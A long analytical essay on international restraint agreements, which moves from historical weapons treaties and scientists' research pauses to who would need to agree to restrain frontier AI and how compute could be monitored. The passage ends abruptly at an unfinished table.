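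Governments tried to ban new weapons in advance at the Hague peace conference of 1899. In one declaration they agreed not to drop explosives from balloons for five years. By the time a second conference renewed the ban in 1907, aircraft had begun to look useful, and Germany, France, Russia, Italy and Japan did not sign. Italian airmen dropped bombs in Libya in 1911, and all the main powers bombed from the air in the First World War.

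A second Hague declaration banned projectiles whose only purpose was to spread poisonous gas. By 1914 the main European powers had all accepted it, so this agreement did include the states able to make such weapons. In April 1915 Germany released chlorine near Ypres from cylinders, which it said were not projectiles. Its enemies responded with gas, and both sides were soon firing gas shells. Germany had expected to gain from surprise, and the declaration gave it no reason to expect a penalty worse than retaliation in kind.

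### Good compliance and shallow promises

Countries keep most of the treaties they sign, and they rarely punish one another for violations. The lawyers Abram and Antonia Chayes, among others, concluded that punishment matters little. They argued that countries mostly fail to comply because a treaty is unclear or because they lack money or administrative capacity, and that the remedy is advice, help and openness.

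Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that countries choose which treaties to write. They compare this to a school orchestra that rehearses less after a budget cut but makes no more mistakes, because it has switched to easier music. They define a treaty's depth as how far it makes countries depart from what they would have done anyway. A shallow treaty needs little enforcement because nobody gains much by breaking it.

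They illustrate this with two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 per cent without a treaty. With a discount factor of 0.95, the threat of two periods of retaliation is enough to sustain a 5 per cent tariff cut. Deeper cuts need the threat of longer retaliation, because the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. The deepest cut the countries can sustain is about 37 per cent, which requires the threat of permanent retaliation.

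Downs and colleagues found the pattern they expected in American arms control. SALT II, for example, would have let both superpowers increase their nuclear weapons by 50 to 70 per cent. They accept that later missile treaties went deeper, but suspect that changes in the Soviet Union made those cuts less of a sacrifice. In trade and in European integration, governments strengthened enforcement as they deepened their commitments.

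They thought the Montreal Protocol was shallow too, citing other economists' finding that it required cuts that polluters were already prepared to make. That criticism fits the protocol's early years better than its later ones. In 1990 members agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the deadline up to 1996 for richer countries. The Chayeses' view also explains one important breach. Russia missed the 1996 deadline because its industry could not afford to switch, and other countries paid to close its CFC factories. But they also restricted its CFC exports, so the case does not show that help alone would have worked.

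If large groups tend to write shallow treaties, one remedy is to start with the most willing countries. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, argue that this strategy is rational and helps explain why many international organisations begin small and expand. Suppose that five countries want to cut a pollutant by 80, 70, 60, 20 and 10 per cent. If all five write the treaty by consensus, the least willing can hold the cut to 10 per cent. If the first three start without the others, they can agree on 60 per cent, and newcomers have to accept that figure. This works only if the two reluctant countries eventually prefer making a larger cut than they would like to staying out, and a trade clause or a fund can bring about that change.

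Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, shows that the trade-off between how many countries join a treaty and how much it requires of them comes from assuming that every member must do the same. If countries can accept different obligations, the reluctant ones need not weaken the commitments of the rest. The Montreal Protocol did this by giving developing countries an extra ten years to comply. But when a single builder of a technology could cause a disaster, exempting a reluctant country defeats the treaty's purpose.

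Adding members may also weaken an agreement later. *A Deepening/Widening Tradeoff?* raises this possibility about world trade talks, where decisions need consensus. Twenty-three countries began the system in 1947, and by 1994 more than a hundred had completed an ambitious round of negotiations. The next round opened in 2001 with over 140 members and never fully concluded. Trade had also become more contentious by then, so the larger membership may not be the only cause.

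### Rule by the few

The NPT allows five countries to keep weapons that it forbids to everyone else. India called this nuclear apartheid and never signed. Critics complain that the five have used their power to escape their side of the bargain. In 1995 non-nuclear countries could have extended the treaty for a limited period, which would have let them demand progress on disarmament before each renewal. *A subtle call to greatness* describes how the United States outmanoeuvred a large majority of the world's countries and made the treaty permanent, without conditions.

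Defenders reply that a country without nuclear weapons is safer if its neighbours have none either, and that it would have lost this benefit if the superpowers had waited for everyone to agree on equal terms. Most countries joined willingly, and they got inspections, technology and a promise of disarmament. The world's stock of warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in the 1980s to 12,241 in January 2025, but mainly because of American and Russian decisions that no other NPT member could enforce. Some nuclear powers are now adding warheads.

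The reply is good enough to justify starting with a few states, but it is a weaker argument for letting those few decide alone forever. Under Coe and Vaynman's theory, even a cynical great power has a reason to care, because if too many countries come to see the bargain as a fraud, fewer will comply willingly, and enforcing it will take more coercion than the great powers can sustain.

### Speed, depth, durability and coverage

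| Treaty | Talks began, took effect | What members gave up | Capable countries outside | Main breach or failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT | 1965, 1970 | Nuclear weapons, except for five members | India, Israel, Pakistan; North Korea since 2003 | Secret Iraqi and North Korean programmes |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 1969, 1975 | Biological weapons, without inspection | A few, including Israel | Soviet programme, hidden for about 15 years |
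| Chemical Weapons Convention | 1984, 1997 | 72,000 tonnes of declared agents | Israel, Egypt, North Korea | Syrian attacks after joining |
| Montreal Protocol | 1986, 1989 | Half of CFC use, later nearly all | None since 2009 | Illegal CFC-11 production |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017, 2021 | Almost nothing they had | All nine nuclear powers | No effect on arsenals so far |
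| Hague ban on bombing from the air | 1907, 1909 | Bombing from aircraft | Germany, France, Russia, Italy, Japan | Bombing from 1911 |

A large group can write a treaty quickly when none of its members would have to give up much. Negotiators finished the text of the nuclear prohibition treaty in under four months, about as fast as five naval powers reached agreement in Washington in 1922. The chemical convention took the longest because countries with stockpiles had to agree on who would inspect them.

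The treaties that many states joined have lasted well. The NPT has been in force for 56 years, while the ABM and INF treaties ended after about 30. A treaty between two powers ends when one of them leaves, but the NPT survived North Korea's departure because the other members still benefited from one another's restraint. However, a treaty can stay in force while a member violates it, as the Biological Weapons Convention did when the Soviet Union, one of its founders, broke it on an industrial scale.

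These cases don't show the effect of membership size on its own, because the successful treaties with many members also had a core of powerful states, and those without such a core required little of their signatories. The technologies also differed. The ozone negotiators had feasible substitutes and could check compliance by measuring the atmosphere, and no weapons treaty has had both advantages.

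## Pauses agreed among scientists

A government that signs a treaty can order its own laboratories to stop work, but scientists who call for a pause can only ask, because they have no authority over colleagues at other universities or in other countries. Biologists have nevertheless asked one another to refrain from splicing genes (1974), making bird flu more contagious (2012), editing the genes of future children (2015), and building mirror-image bacteria (2024).

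### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and put it into bacteria, which copied it. They called the joined DNA recombinant DNA. Some feared that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a cancer virus might escape and infect people. The Stanford biochemist Paul Berg had already put off one of his own experiments for this reason. In April 1974 he met a small group of colleagues at MIT to discuss the hazards.

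That July, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues published an open letter in *Science*. Its 11 signatories included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the main method the year before. They asked biologists everywhere to defer experiments that would give bacteria new toxins, new resistance to antibiotics, or genes from animal viruses. Other work with recombinant DNA could go on.

Laboratories did not have to sign up for the pause, so it is unclear how many it bound. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, but the method was simple and spreading quickly. Cohen had some control over the materials, and he asked laboratories that wanted his plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, to promise not to use it to make dangerous combinations of DNA.

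Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls the pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and says it was "universally observed". That can only refer to open research, since the secret Soviet weapons programme was expanding in those years. The programme later used genetic engineering to make bacteria resistant to antibiotics.

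In February 1975 about 150 scientists from several countries met at Asilomar, California, and agreed to replace the pause with safety rules. The National Academy of Sciences' *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1975) matched precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. For riskier work, biologists would need sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments remained off limits, such as copying genes from the most dangerous pathogens. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, made these principles conditions of its grants.

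Several things made the pause easy to keep. It covered a narrow set of experiments, and everyone knew that scientists would soon meet to reconsider it. The scientists who were furthest ahead had signed, so others did not have to fear falling further behind them during the pause. Most researchers depended on public grants, and Britain's Medical Research Council told its staff to comply. A biologist who did a forbidden experiment in secret would have gained little, because scientists win credit by publishing, and publication would have exposed the breach.

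Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's method in November 1974, during the pause, and in April 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies. The NIH rules did not bind companies that took no federal money. In 1977 university researchers in San Francisco who were racing to copy the gene for insulin admitted using a plasmid before NIH had certified it. By then most biologists thought the original fears were exaggerated, and NIH began to relax the rules within a few years. Asilomar therefore shows that scientists can stop for some months while they work out what is safe, but not that they could have kept up a pause for a decade under pressure from companies with a product to sell.

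### Contagious bird flu

In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a virologist in Rotterdam, announced that he had altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. H5N1 had killed more than half the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread between people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who worked in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had made a similar virus.

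The pause began four months later. Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues (2012), in *Pause on avian flu transmission research*, promised to stop such experiments for 60 days. The letter had 39 signatories from America, Europe and Asia, but only two teams had made such viruses, and NIH had funded both. According to CIDRAP's *Researchers announce pause in controversial H5N1 studies*, the chair of the US government's biosecurity advisory board had promoted the idea with Fouchier and Kawaoka, partly on the model of the recombinant DNA moratorium.

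The pause was planned for 60 days but lasted just over a year. In February 2012, experts meeting at the World Health Organization (WHO) recommended extending it without setting a new end date. Both teams published their results in full that spring and summer, so the pause delayed new experiments but did not keep the existing methods secret.

Governments then disagreed about what precautions the work needed. In October, Fouchier, García-Sastre and Kawaoka (2012), in *The pause on avian H5N1 influenza virus transmission research should be ended*, pointed out that the Dutch government's advisers were satisfied with an enhanced version of the second-highest level of containment. Canada required the highest level. If the pause had continued until every country agreed, it might never have ended.

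In January 2013 the researchers declared the pause over. In *Transmission Studies Resume for Avian Flu*, Fouchier, García-Sastre and colleagues explained that some countries had met the aims of the pause and others were close to doing so. The United States had not yet met them. Scientific American's *Research into Contagious Bird Flu Starts After Moratorium* reported that investigators in the Netherlands, Canada and China could go back to work, while laboratories with American funding had to wait for a ruling. The scientists who had called the pause also decided when to end it, although the public bore much of the risk.

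In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that could make influenza and the coronaviruses SARS and MERS more dangerous. It replaced this pause with case-by-case review in December 2017, and reviewers later allowed Fouchier's and Kawaoka's work to resume. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another suspension, which stopped about 40 projects, roughly half of them on tuberculosis.

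*United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) later permanently banned funding for work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, if the consequences for society could be severe. In *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* (2026), a newsletter for a group that campaigns against such work, Wain-Hobson interprets the policy as prohibiting experiments like the two from 2011.

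Researchers must certify that their projects do not fall under the ban, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of these certifications each year. A violator can lose its federal grants and be ineligible for new ones for up to five years. This sanction is far stronger than any that scientists can impose on one another, but it works only if the violator wants federal money. Extending the ban to privately funded work would require further legislation.

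The definition of dangerous work is also disputed. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter oversight, worries that the vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. In 1974 a biologist could tell fairly easily whether an experiment was on the deferred list, but a researcher today has to predict whether an experiment might make a pathogen more dangerous, and honest experts may disagree about that.

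### Gene-edited children

A person whose genes were edited as an early embryo can pass the edits to their descendants. The gene-editing tool CRISPR made such edits much easier, and in 2015 Chinese researchers reported trying it on human embryos that could not develop into babies. That December, the American, British and Chinese academies of science held a summit in Washington. In their closing statement, the organisers said it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with an edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety problems and there was broad agreement in society. They supported laboratory research and did not call for a ban. They also did not appoint anyone to decide when a team had met their conditions.

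In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui revealed that he had edited the embryos of twin girls to make them resistant to HIV. His team had forged ethics documents. Several foreign scientists had known something of his plans, and some had advised him against them, but none had stopped him or warned the public. The breach came to light when a journalist found the trial's registration and He, who wanted recognition, released videos about it. By then the twins had been born and nobody could reverse the edits.

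Scientists around the world condemned He Jiankui's work, and his university dismissed him. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019 and fined him three million yuan. China later made implanting edited embryos a specific crime. The punishment was severe by the standards of science, but it came from a state. He Jiankui could not have foreseen its severity because the Chinese guidelines at the time set no clear penalty.

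He Jiankui's experiment is an example of the unilateralist's curse, because he judged the benefits to be worth the risks when nearly all his colleagues did not. Many teams could have tried the same thing, since the materials were cheap and any fertility clinic can implant an embryo. If 500 teams were capable of it and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of trying in any year, the chance of at least one attempt within three years would be 78 per cent. A breach could therefore happen even if almost everybody kept to the norm.

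The breach led some scientists to ask for a firmer commitment. In March 2019 a group that included Berg and two CRISPR pioneers called for a global moratorium of fixed length, perhaps five years, during which countries would promise not to allow births from edited embryos. Others preferred to set standards for future use. In 2021 a WHO committee recommended a confidential way to report suspect work, which might have helped those who knew of He's plans.

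About 70 countries now prohibit the birth of gene-edited babies, according to *New breakthroughs may bring us closer to gene-edited babies* (Hunt, 2026). Meanwhile, the technical obstacles have shrunk. The older form of CRISPR cuts both strands of DNA and can cause an embryo to lose a whole chromosome. Two recent studies of embryos used base editing, which changes one letter of DNA at a time. Hunt quotes a biologist who considered editing embryos a non-starter six years ago and now thinks it might become possible for treating disease, though considerable obstacles remain.

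Commercial pressure has grown too. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting in Berkeley in June 2025 where about 100 people, including investors, scientists and prospective parents, discussed genetic engineering of embryos. Three start-ups were then considering offering it. *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (Stein, 2026) reports that one of them closed in March 2026 and that its co-founder, Cathy Tie, started another, Origin Genomics, which aims to show that editing can be safe enough for making babies. Much of the established industry opposes this push. In May 2025 three organisations representing gene-therapy researchers and companies called for a ten-year moratorium. Their members treat existing patients and have a lot to lose from a scandal, while a start-up devoted to editing embryos has no business unless the norm changes.

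### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of hands. Life on Earth uses right-handed DNA and left-handed proteins. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. Nobody has built one, so mirror bacteria are the closest current case of scientists forgoing a technology before anybody has it.

In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and colleagues published the main warning, *Confronting risks of mirror life*. They argued that immune systems might fail to recognise a mirror bacterium and that the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect it. It might then spread through many ecosystems and cause lethal infections in people, animals and plants. Engineers could make it dependent on a nutrient not found in nature, but evolution or an accident might defeat this safeguard, and another laboratory could remove it on purpose.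 The benefits of a mirror bacterium seemed small by comparison, since chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one.

The 38 authors included the genome pioneer Craig Venter, two Nobel laureates and several scientists working in China. Some had wanted to build mirror bacteria. The lead author, Kate Adamala, had worked towards mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Adamala and colleagues thought the capability was at least ten years away. They asked governments not to permit research aimed at creating mirror bacteria and funders not to pay for it.

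The danger remains a prediction, because nobody can test a mirror bacterium without making one. British government advisers noted that reversed molecules might also make it harder for the bacterium to infect ordinary cells. But if the benefits are slight, even a small chance of such a disaster makes building the bacterium a bad choice for anyone who accepts the analysis, so there is little of the temptation shown in the payoff table to be the lone builder.

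RAND, an American research institute, lists those who do not accept the pause in a strategy summarised by Homeland Security Newswire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*: scientists who reject the warnings, others who think they can control the organism, and governments that imagine it as a usable weapon. Some laboratories have said they aim to build a mirror cell. This is a weakest-link problem, because one success anywhere could be enough for a catastrophe.

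Official bodies have responded earlier than they did in the other cases, though mostly with advice. The UK Government's *Mirror life* reports a meeting of experts in January 2025 that distinguished work on single mirror molecules from work on anything able to reproduce itself. Scientists gathered at the Pasteur Institute in Paris that June to call for international action. In March 2026 the UN Scientific Advisory Board advised putting international safeguards in place well before mirror life becomes possible. The American funding ban of July 2026 explicitly covers creating mirror organisms, but as of September no government had passed a law against creating them.

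Researchers also disagree about where to stop. Adamala and colleagues would prevent anyone from making a complete mirror genome or the full set of proteins that a mirror cell needs. Some scientists would stop earlier, at a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins, according to WHO's *Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life* (2026). A mirror ribosome could produce long-lasting drugs cheaply, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to a mirror cell. Stopping earlier gives more warning of a breach but sacrifices more potential medicines. There is no established way to decide which research to restrict, according to RAND's *Mirror life research trajectories*.

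Restraint is easier for now because few laboratories can do advanced mirror chemistry. But the UN board, quoted in BBC Science Focus, warns that further progress could lower the cost and widen the range of people who might try. RAND wants the United States to first agree on restraint with other scientific powers, above all China, and to share research openly with them. American policy partly works against this, because the rules that stop funding for mirror organisms also forbid federal support for life-science research in "countries of concern", which Trump's 2025 order said include China.

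### What the pauses had in common

| Case | Capable laboratories | Commercial pressure | Control over money and materials | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | Few in 1974, growing fast | Little until 1976 | Mostly public grants; few sources of materials | Kept; NIH rules in 1976 |
| Contagious bird flu | Two had done it, others could | Very little | Mostly public grants; secure laboratories | Kept for a year; US funding limits from 2014 |
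| Gene-edited children | Many | Growing | Private money; cheap, ordinary supplies | Broken in 2018; criminal law in China |
| Mirror life | None yet | Little for organisms, some for molecules | Specialised and expensive chemistry | Not yet tested; US funding ban in 2026 |

The pauses held where few laboratories could do the work and public funders paid for most of it. Four cases are too few to tell which condition mattered more, and the length of the pause may have mattered as much as either. The biologists who paused in 1974 and the virologists who paused in 2012 expected to resume work within months. The norm against gene-edited children had no end date, and He Jiankui broke it within three years.

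A pause may also hold only because nobody could yet do the work, or nobody could profit from it. Biologists took up recombinant DNA eagerly after Asilomar, and Fouchier planned to restart his experiments within weeks of the 2013 announcement that their pause was over, which suggests that both pauses held back people who wanted to go ahead. It is harder to tell why no gene-edited births have been confirmed since He's experiments. His prison sentence may have deterred others, but the older method was so likely to damage embryos that few competent doctors would have wanted to use it. If base editing removes that problem, the start-ups will be a better test of whether scientists hold back when they could go ahead.

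These pauses relied largely on openness. Scientists want credit for what they find, so they tend to publish it, and their colleagues can then see who broke the agreement. This check is weaker for companies that can sell a product without publishing how it works, as AI developers often do, and it is absent in secret weapons programmes. It is also slow. He Jiankui's colleagues learned the full story only after the twins were born, and a published result might be the first sign that somebody had already built a mirror organism.

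## Who would have to agree to restrain frontier AI

As with mirror chemistry, only a few laboratories can train the most capable AI models so far. In early 2025 Amodei told ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, that three to five American companies could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek had just become the first Chinese company to do so. Other Chinese companies have since done the same.

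The table lists leading developers in spring 2026. The scores come from an index in which Epoch AI, a research institute, combines the results of many tests into one number.

| Developer | Country | Best model listed | Released | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | United States | GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 159 |
| Google | United States | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 157 |
| Anthropic | United States | Claude Opus 4.7 | April 2026 | 156 |
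| Meta | United States | Muse Spark | April 2026 | 155 |
| Moonshot | China | Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 |
| Alibaba | China | Qwen 3.6 Max | April 2026 | 150 |
| Z.ai | China | GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150 |

Two more companies, xAI in the United States and DeepSeek in China, scored 147 and 146 with models from 2025, bringing the total to nine. The cut-off is a matter of judgement. A stricter one would leave only American companies, and a looser one would add firms such as MiniMax in China and Mistral in France. The margins of error are wide enough that Kimi K2.6 might really be level with GPT-5.5 Pro. The leaders remained close in November, when OpenAI's newest model matched Anthropic's on the same index, according to Zvi's *AI #195*.

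These nine companies are all under the jurisdiction of either the United States or China. Amodei pointed out in the 2025 interview that one American law could bind all the American developers, so each would know that the others were following the same rules. He saw no such mechanism between the two countries. A restraint agreement among today's leading developers would therefore need either all nine companies to agree or both governments to bind the companies under their jurisdiction.

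### The chips that all of them need

Training these models takes thousands of specialised chips. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* gives the world's stock in January 2026 in units of one Nvidia chip, the H100. Five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, by Epoch AI's estimate. Google alone holds about a quarter of what manufacturers have sold since 2022, and three quarters of that runs on chips of its own design, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*

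OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all their computing power from other companies, which could in principle enforce a limit by refusing to rent them more. But those companies include two of their rivals, Google and Meta. A lot of the world's AI computing power also lies outside the leading laboratories, so a newcomer with enough money could find chips to rent.

Production is more concentrated than ownership. Only the Dutch company ASML sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC in Taiwan makes most of the advanced AI chips, and three companies (SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron) make nearly all the fast memory they use. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) cites an analysis which found that Huawei, China's main chip designer, would produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and lobbies for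 tighter export controls, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

A few actors can be enough to restrain frontier AI if they control its supply chain, even when many others want to build it. Suppose 20 countries want to train frontier models, and three of them each control a different item essential to training. If those three agree to supply only buyers who accept a limit, the other 17 have to accept it too. The smallest group whose agreement is enough then has at most three members.

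Restraining frontier AI may even require restraint by only one actor. In the 1970s, a single seller of nuclear equipment could undo the restraint of the others, but the companies in the chip supply chain mostly provide different things. If the Netherlands stops exporting ASML's machines, a buyer cannot replace them with memory chips from another company. The three memory makers can replace one another, however, so all three would have to hold back.

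Existing export controls work this way, but they limit only China's supply and leave American developers free to buy all they can afford. To restrain frontier AI, the United States would have to limit its own companies too.

A halt in supply would also not stop anyone who already has chips. An H100 working at 40 per cent of its peak speed performs about 3.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a day. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations to train Kimi K2.5, which 1,700 such chips could do in 100 days. Its more speculative estimate for xAI's Grok 4, one of the largest training runs, is 5 × 10²⁶ operations. About 146,000 chips, roughly 1 per cent of the world's stock, could do that in 100 days. Developers also need chips for experiments, which often take more computing power than the final run, but the existing stock would support many large projects.

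Control of the supply chain may not last either. In 2025 Amodei thought China would probably catch up in chip-making within 10 to 15 years. He considered this too late to matter, because he expected the critical period for AI to come by 2030.

### How fast the few become many

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with suitable chips can run and modify the model. Once people have downloaded the weights, the developer cannot recall them. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, up from its earlier estimate of three months. The UK AI Security Institute puts the lag at four to seven months for cyber tasks, the only tasks its figure covers.

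Chinese models, open and closed, have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* reported in June 2026 that Sacks put the American lead at six to nine months, while Stanford University's AI Index found that China had largely erased it. According to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, Amodei said in November that leading American companies were usually a few months apart and six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models.

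These estimates mostly measure how long ago the leader was where the follower is now. As scaling01 points out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, this is different from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present position. Five months before Moonshot released Kimi K2.6, Google had a model that scored higher. Moonshot might still need much more than five months to match the best model of April 2026, especially if the next step requires chips it cannot get.

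Still, the lags give a rough idea of who would have to take part. A company that stopped alone for three months could lose its place to an American rival, so a pause of that length would need most or all of the five American developers. A year's pause would probably need the Chinese developers too. A pause of several years would also need companies not yet counted as frontier developers, because falling costs would let them catch up.

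Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less computing power. Suppose a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the price of computing power stays the same. The table shows how its cost would fall at three rates of improvement. The middle rate is Amodei's rough figure from 2025.

| Yearly improvement in efficiency | Cost after one year | Cost after two years | Cost after four years |
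|---|---|---|---|
| Threefold | $333 million | $111 million | $12 million |
| Fourfold | $250 million | $63 million | $4 million |
| Sixfold | $167 million | $28 million | $0.8 million |

Nobody knows the rate well. Epoch AI warns that relaxing some of the assumptions behind such estimates could change them by close to a factor of ten. Much of the improvement may come from better data, and some from methods that save a lot only in very large training runs, so a small developer may benefit less than the table suggests. The estimates also depend on which models are compared. Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher than Grok 4 with about a ninetieth of the estimated computing power, but Grok 4 seems to have been inefficient. GPT-5, which scored slightly higher than either, used only about 11 times as much as Kimi K2.5. The table also leaves out salaries and experiments, so a company with $28 million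 might not be able to do two years from now what costs $1 billion today.

Even at the slowest of these rates, the parties to an agreement that capped computing power would have to lower the cap to a ninth of its original level after two years and an eighty-first after four to keep the same capability out of reach. Each reduction would bring more companies and universities under the cap, so an agreement that began with nine developers could eventually require policing hundreds.

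### Copying, theft and borrowed chips

A follower can also take capability from the leaders. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the answers that a stronger one gives. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* lists Anthropic's accusations that Moonshot collected over 3.4 million exchanges with its Claude models and MiniMax over 13 million. In September 2026 Anthropic described a much larger campaign by Alibaba, with 151 million exchanges, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*

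Distillation, which means training one model on another's answers, works well but has limits. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares DeepSeek's R1 model with smaller models distilled from it. R1 scored 97 per cent on a mathematics test and 72 per cent on a test of advanced science. A somewhat smaller copy scored 94 and 62, and a very small one scored 84 and 34. Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several times over, but probably not tenfold, and that copies may do worse outside the tests their developers prepared them for.

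The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that a developer can also reproduce a model's core capabilities without its safety measures. So even if every careful developer joined an agreement, a careless one outside it could still copy their models' capabilities.

Theft of the weights would eliminate the lag, since the thief would need chips only to run the model, not to train it. A company that shelves a finished dangerous model therefore still has to guard it. Mathur reports that Anthropic delayed its next training run partly to improve this protection, and has found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its internal systems.

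Chips are easier to smuggle in small quantities. Amodei told ChinaTalk that export controls were never likely to stop a Chinese company from getting a few tens of thousands of chips, but that a million would cost tens of billions of dollars and be much harder to acquire unnoticed. A few tens of thousands would be more than enough to train a model like Kimi K2.5. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China.

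A company can also avoid importing chips by renting them in another country. Anthropic's paper cites a report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their leading models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres. This was possible because American export law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. Rented chips are easier to control than smuggled ones because the owner can cut off access at once, though the customer keeps any model it has already trained.

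### Whether followers would slow down too

If followers depend on the leaders, restraint at the frontier might slow everyone. ChinaTalk compares Chinese developers to a cyclist who saves energy by riding close behind another. It cites a calculation by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones. That should give the American laboratories a lead of about 13 months, but distillation reduces it by about six and a half months.

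On these figures, each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a country's lead. If American companies gave up half of theirs, they would keep a lead of about three months, provided distillation remained as useful as it is now. If they gave up three quarters, they would have no lead left. ChinaTalk concludes that with modest limits on computing power, the United States would lose part of its lead but probably not all of it, so it could regulate its own companies without waiting for China.

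The opposing view is that restraint mainly gives followers time to catch up. In 2025 Amodei said it was "absolutely correct" that China would jump ahead if the United States slowed down. He proposed using export controls to build a lead of perhaps two years and spending six months of it on safety. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, adds that Chinese developers keep what they gain from distilling each generation of American models. If AI then begins to speed up AI research, they may need the leaders less.

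Which view is right may depend on what the leaders stop doing. If they stop training but keep selling their newest models, a follower seven months behind can still learn from those better models, and could close much of the gap during a six-month pause. If they keep training but delay each release by six months, the follower has to wait longer for something to copy. The second policy protects the lead better, but it doesn't slow capability growth inside the leading companies.

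The America First Policy Institute's *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI* argues that China's steady lag is evidence of copying, because independent research would not keep Chinese models so consistently a few months behind. But a steady lag also fits Epoch AI's explanation that the gap in computing power has stayed roughly the same.

A better test of how much Chinese progress depends on copying would be how Chinese models fare as copying becomes harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning from users, and Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its measures have cut the data available to distillers by 90 to 99 per cent. These measures protect mathematics better than programming, because customers can still see a model's code edits and the tests it runs. If Chinese progress depends heavily on copying, Chinese models should fall further behind in mathematics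 while keeping up in programming. If they keep up in both, their developers are probably doing more of the work themselves or have found a way around the measures.

Long delays in release would provide another test. If American companies held back a new kind of model for six months and Chinese equivalents arrived about six months later than usual, that would suggest that Chinese companies had been waiting for something to copy. Anthropic's six-week delay in training is too short to show this, because new models appear only every few weeks or months and the Chinese lag has already varied by ten months without any pause. A longer delay would be more informative, but if Chinese companies didn't need American models to copy, the United States would lose much of its lead.

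## Whether a breach of an AI agreement could be detected and punished

Nine companies, or two governments, are few enough to negotiate, but each would still want to know that the others were not secretly training a forbidden model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), named after a language model, proposed an early scheme for checking this. AI chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model they were training. Developers would keep enough records to prove how each snapshot was produced, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could collect a large number in secret.

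Most later schemes also monitor chips, because chips are physical objects and nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, divide the work into three tasks: tracking new chips, finding undeclared existing chips, and checking how declared chips are used. (A GPU is the type of chip most developers use.) They compared eight proposals and concluded that undeclared chips are the weakest point.

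### Chip registers and hidden data centres

A register would give each new chip a number and record where it goes. This is feasible because few factories make the chips. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) expects a register to need engineering work but no fundamental research. Software could also check a chip's location. The chip answers a coded message from a server, and the delay sets a limit on how far the chip can be from the server, since no signal travels faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years.

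A register of new chips does not account for those already sold. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of about 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think much of the rest could be traced, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. The largest hidden cluster would then contain at most that many chips, and the missing chips probably have many different owners.

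Satellites can find a large data centre by its cooling equipment. The table shows what Koopmanschap and Barten say is visible, along with how long each site would take to reach the lowest and highest training limits in the proposals they compared. It assumes, as before, that chips run at 40 per cent of their peak speed.

| Chips (H100 equivalents) | Power | Visible from above | Time to 10²⁴ operations | Time to 10²⁷ operations |
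|---|---|---|---|---|
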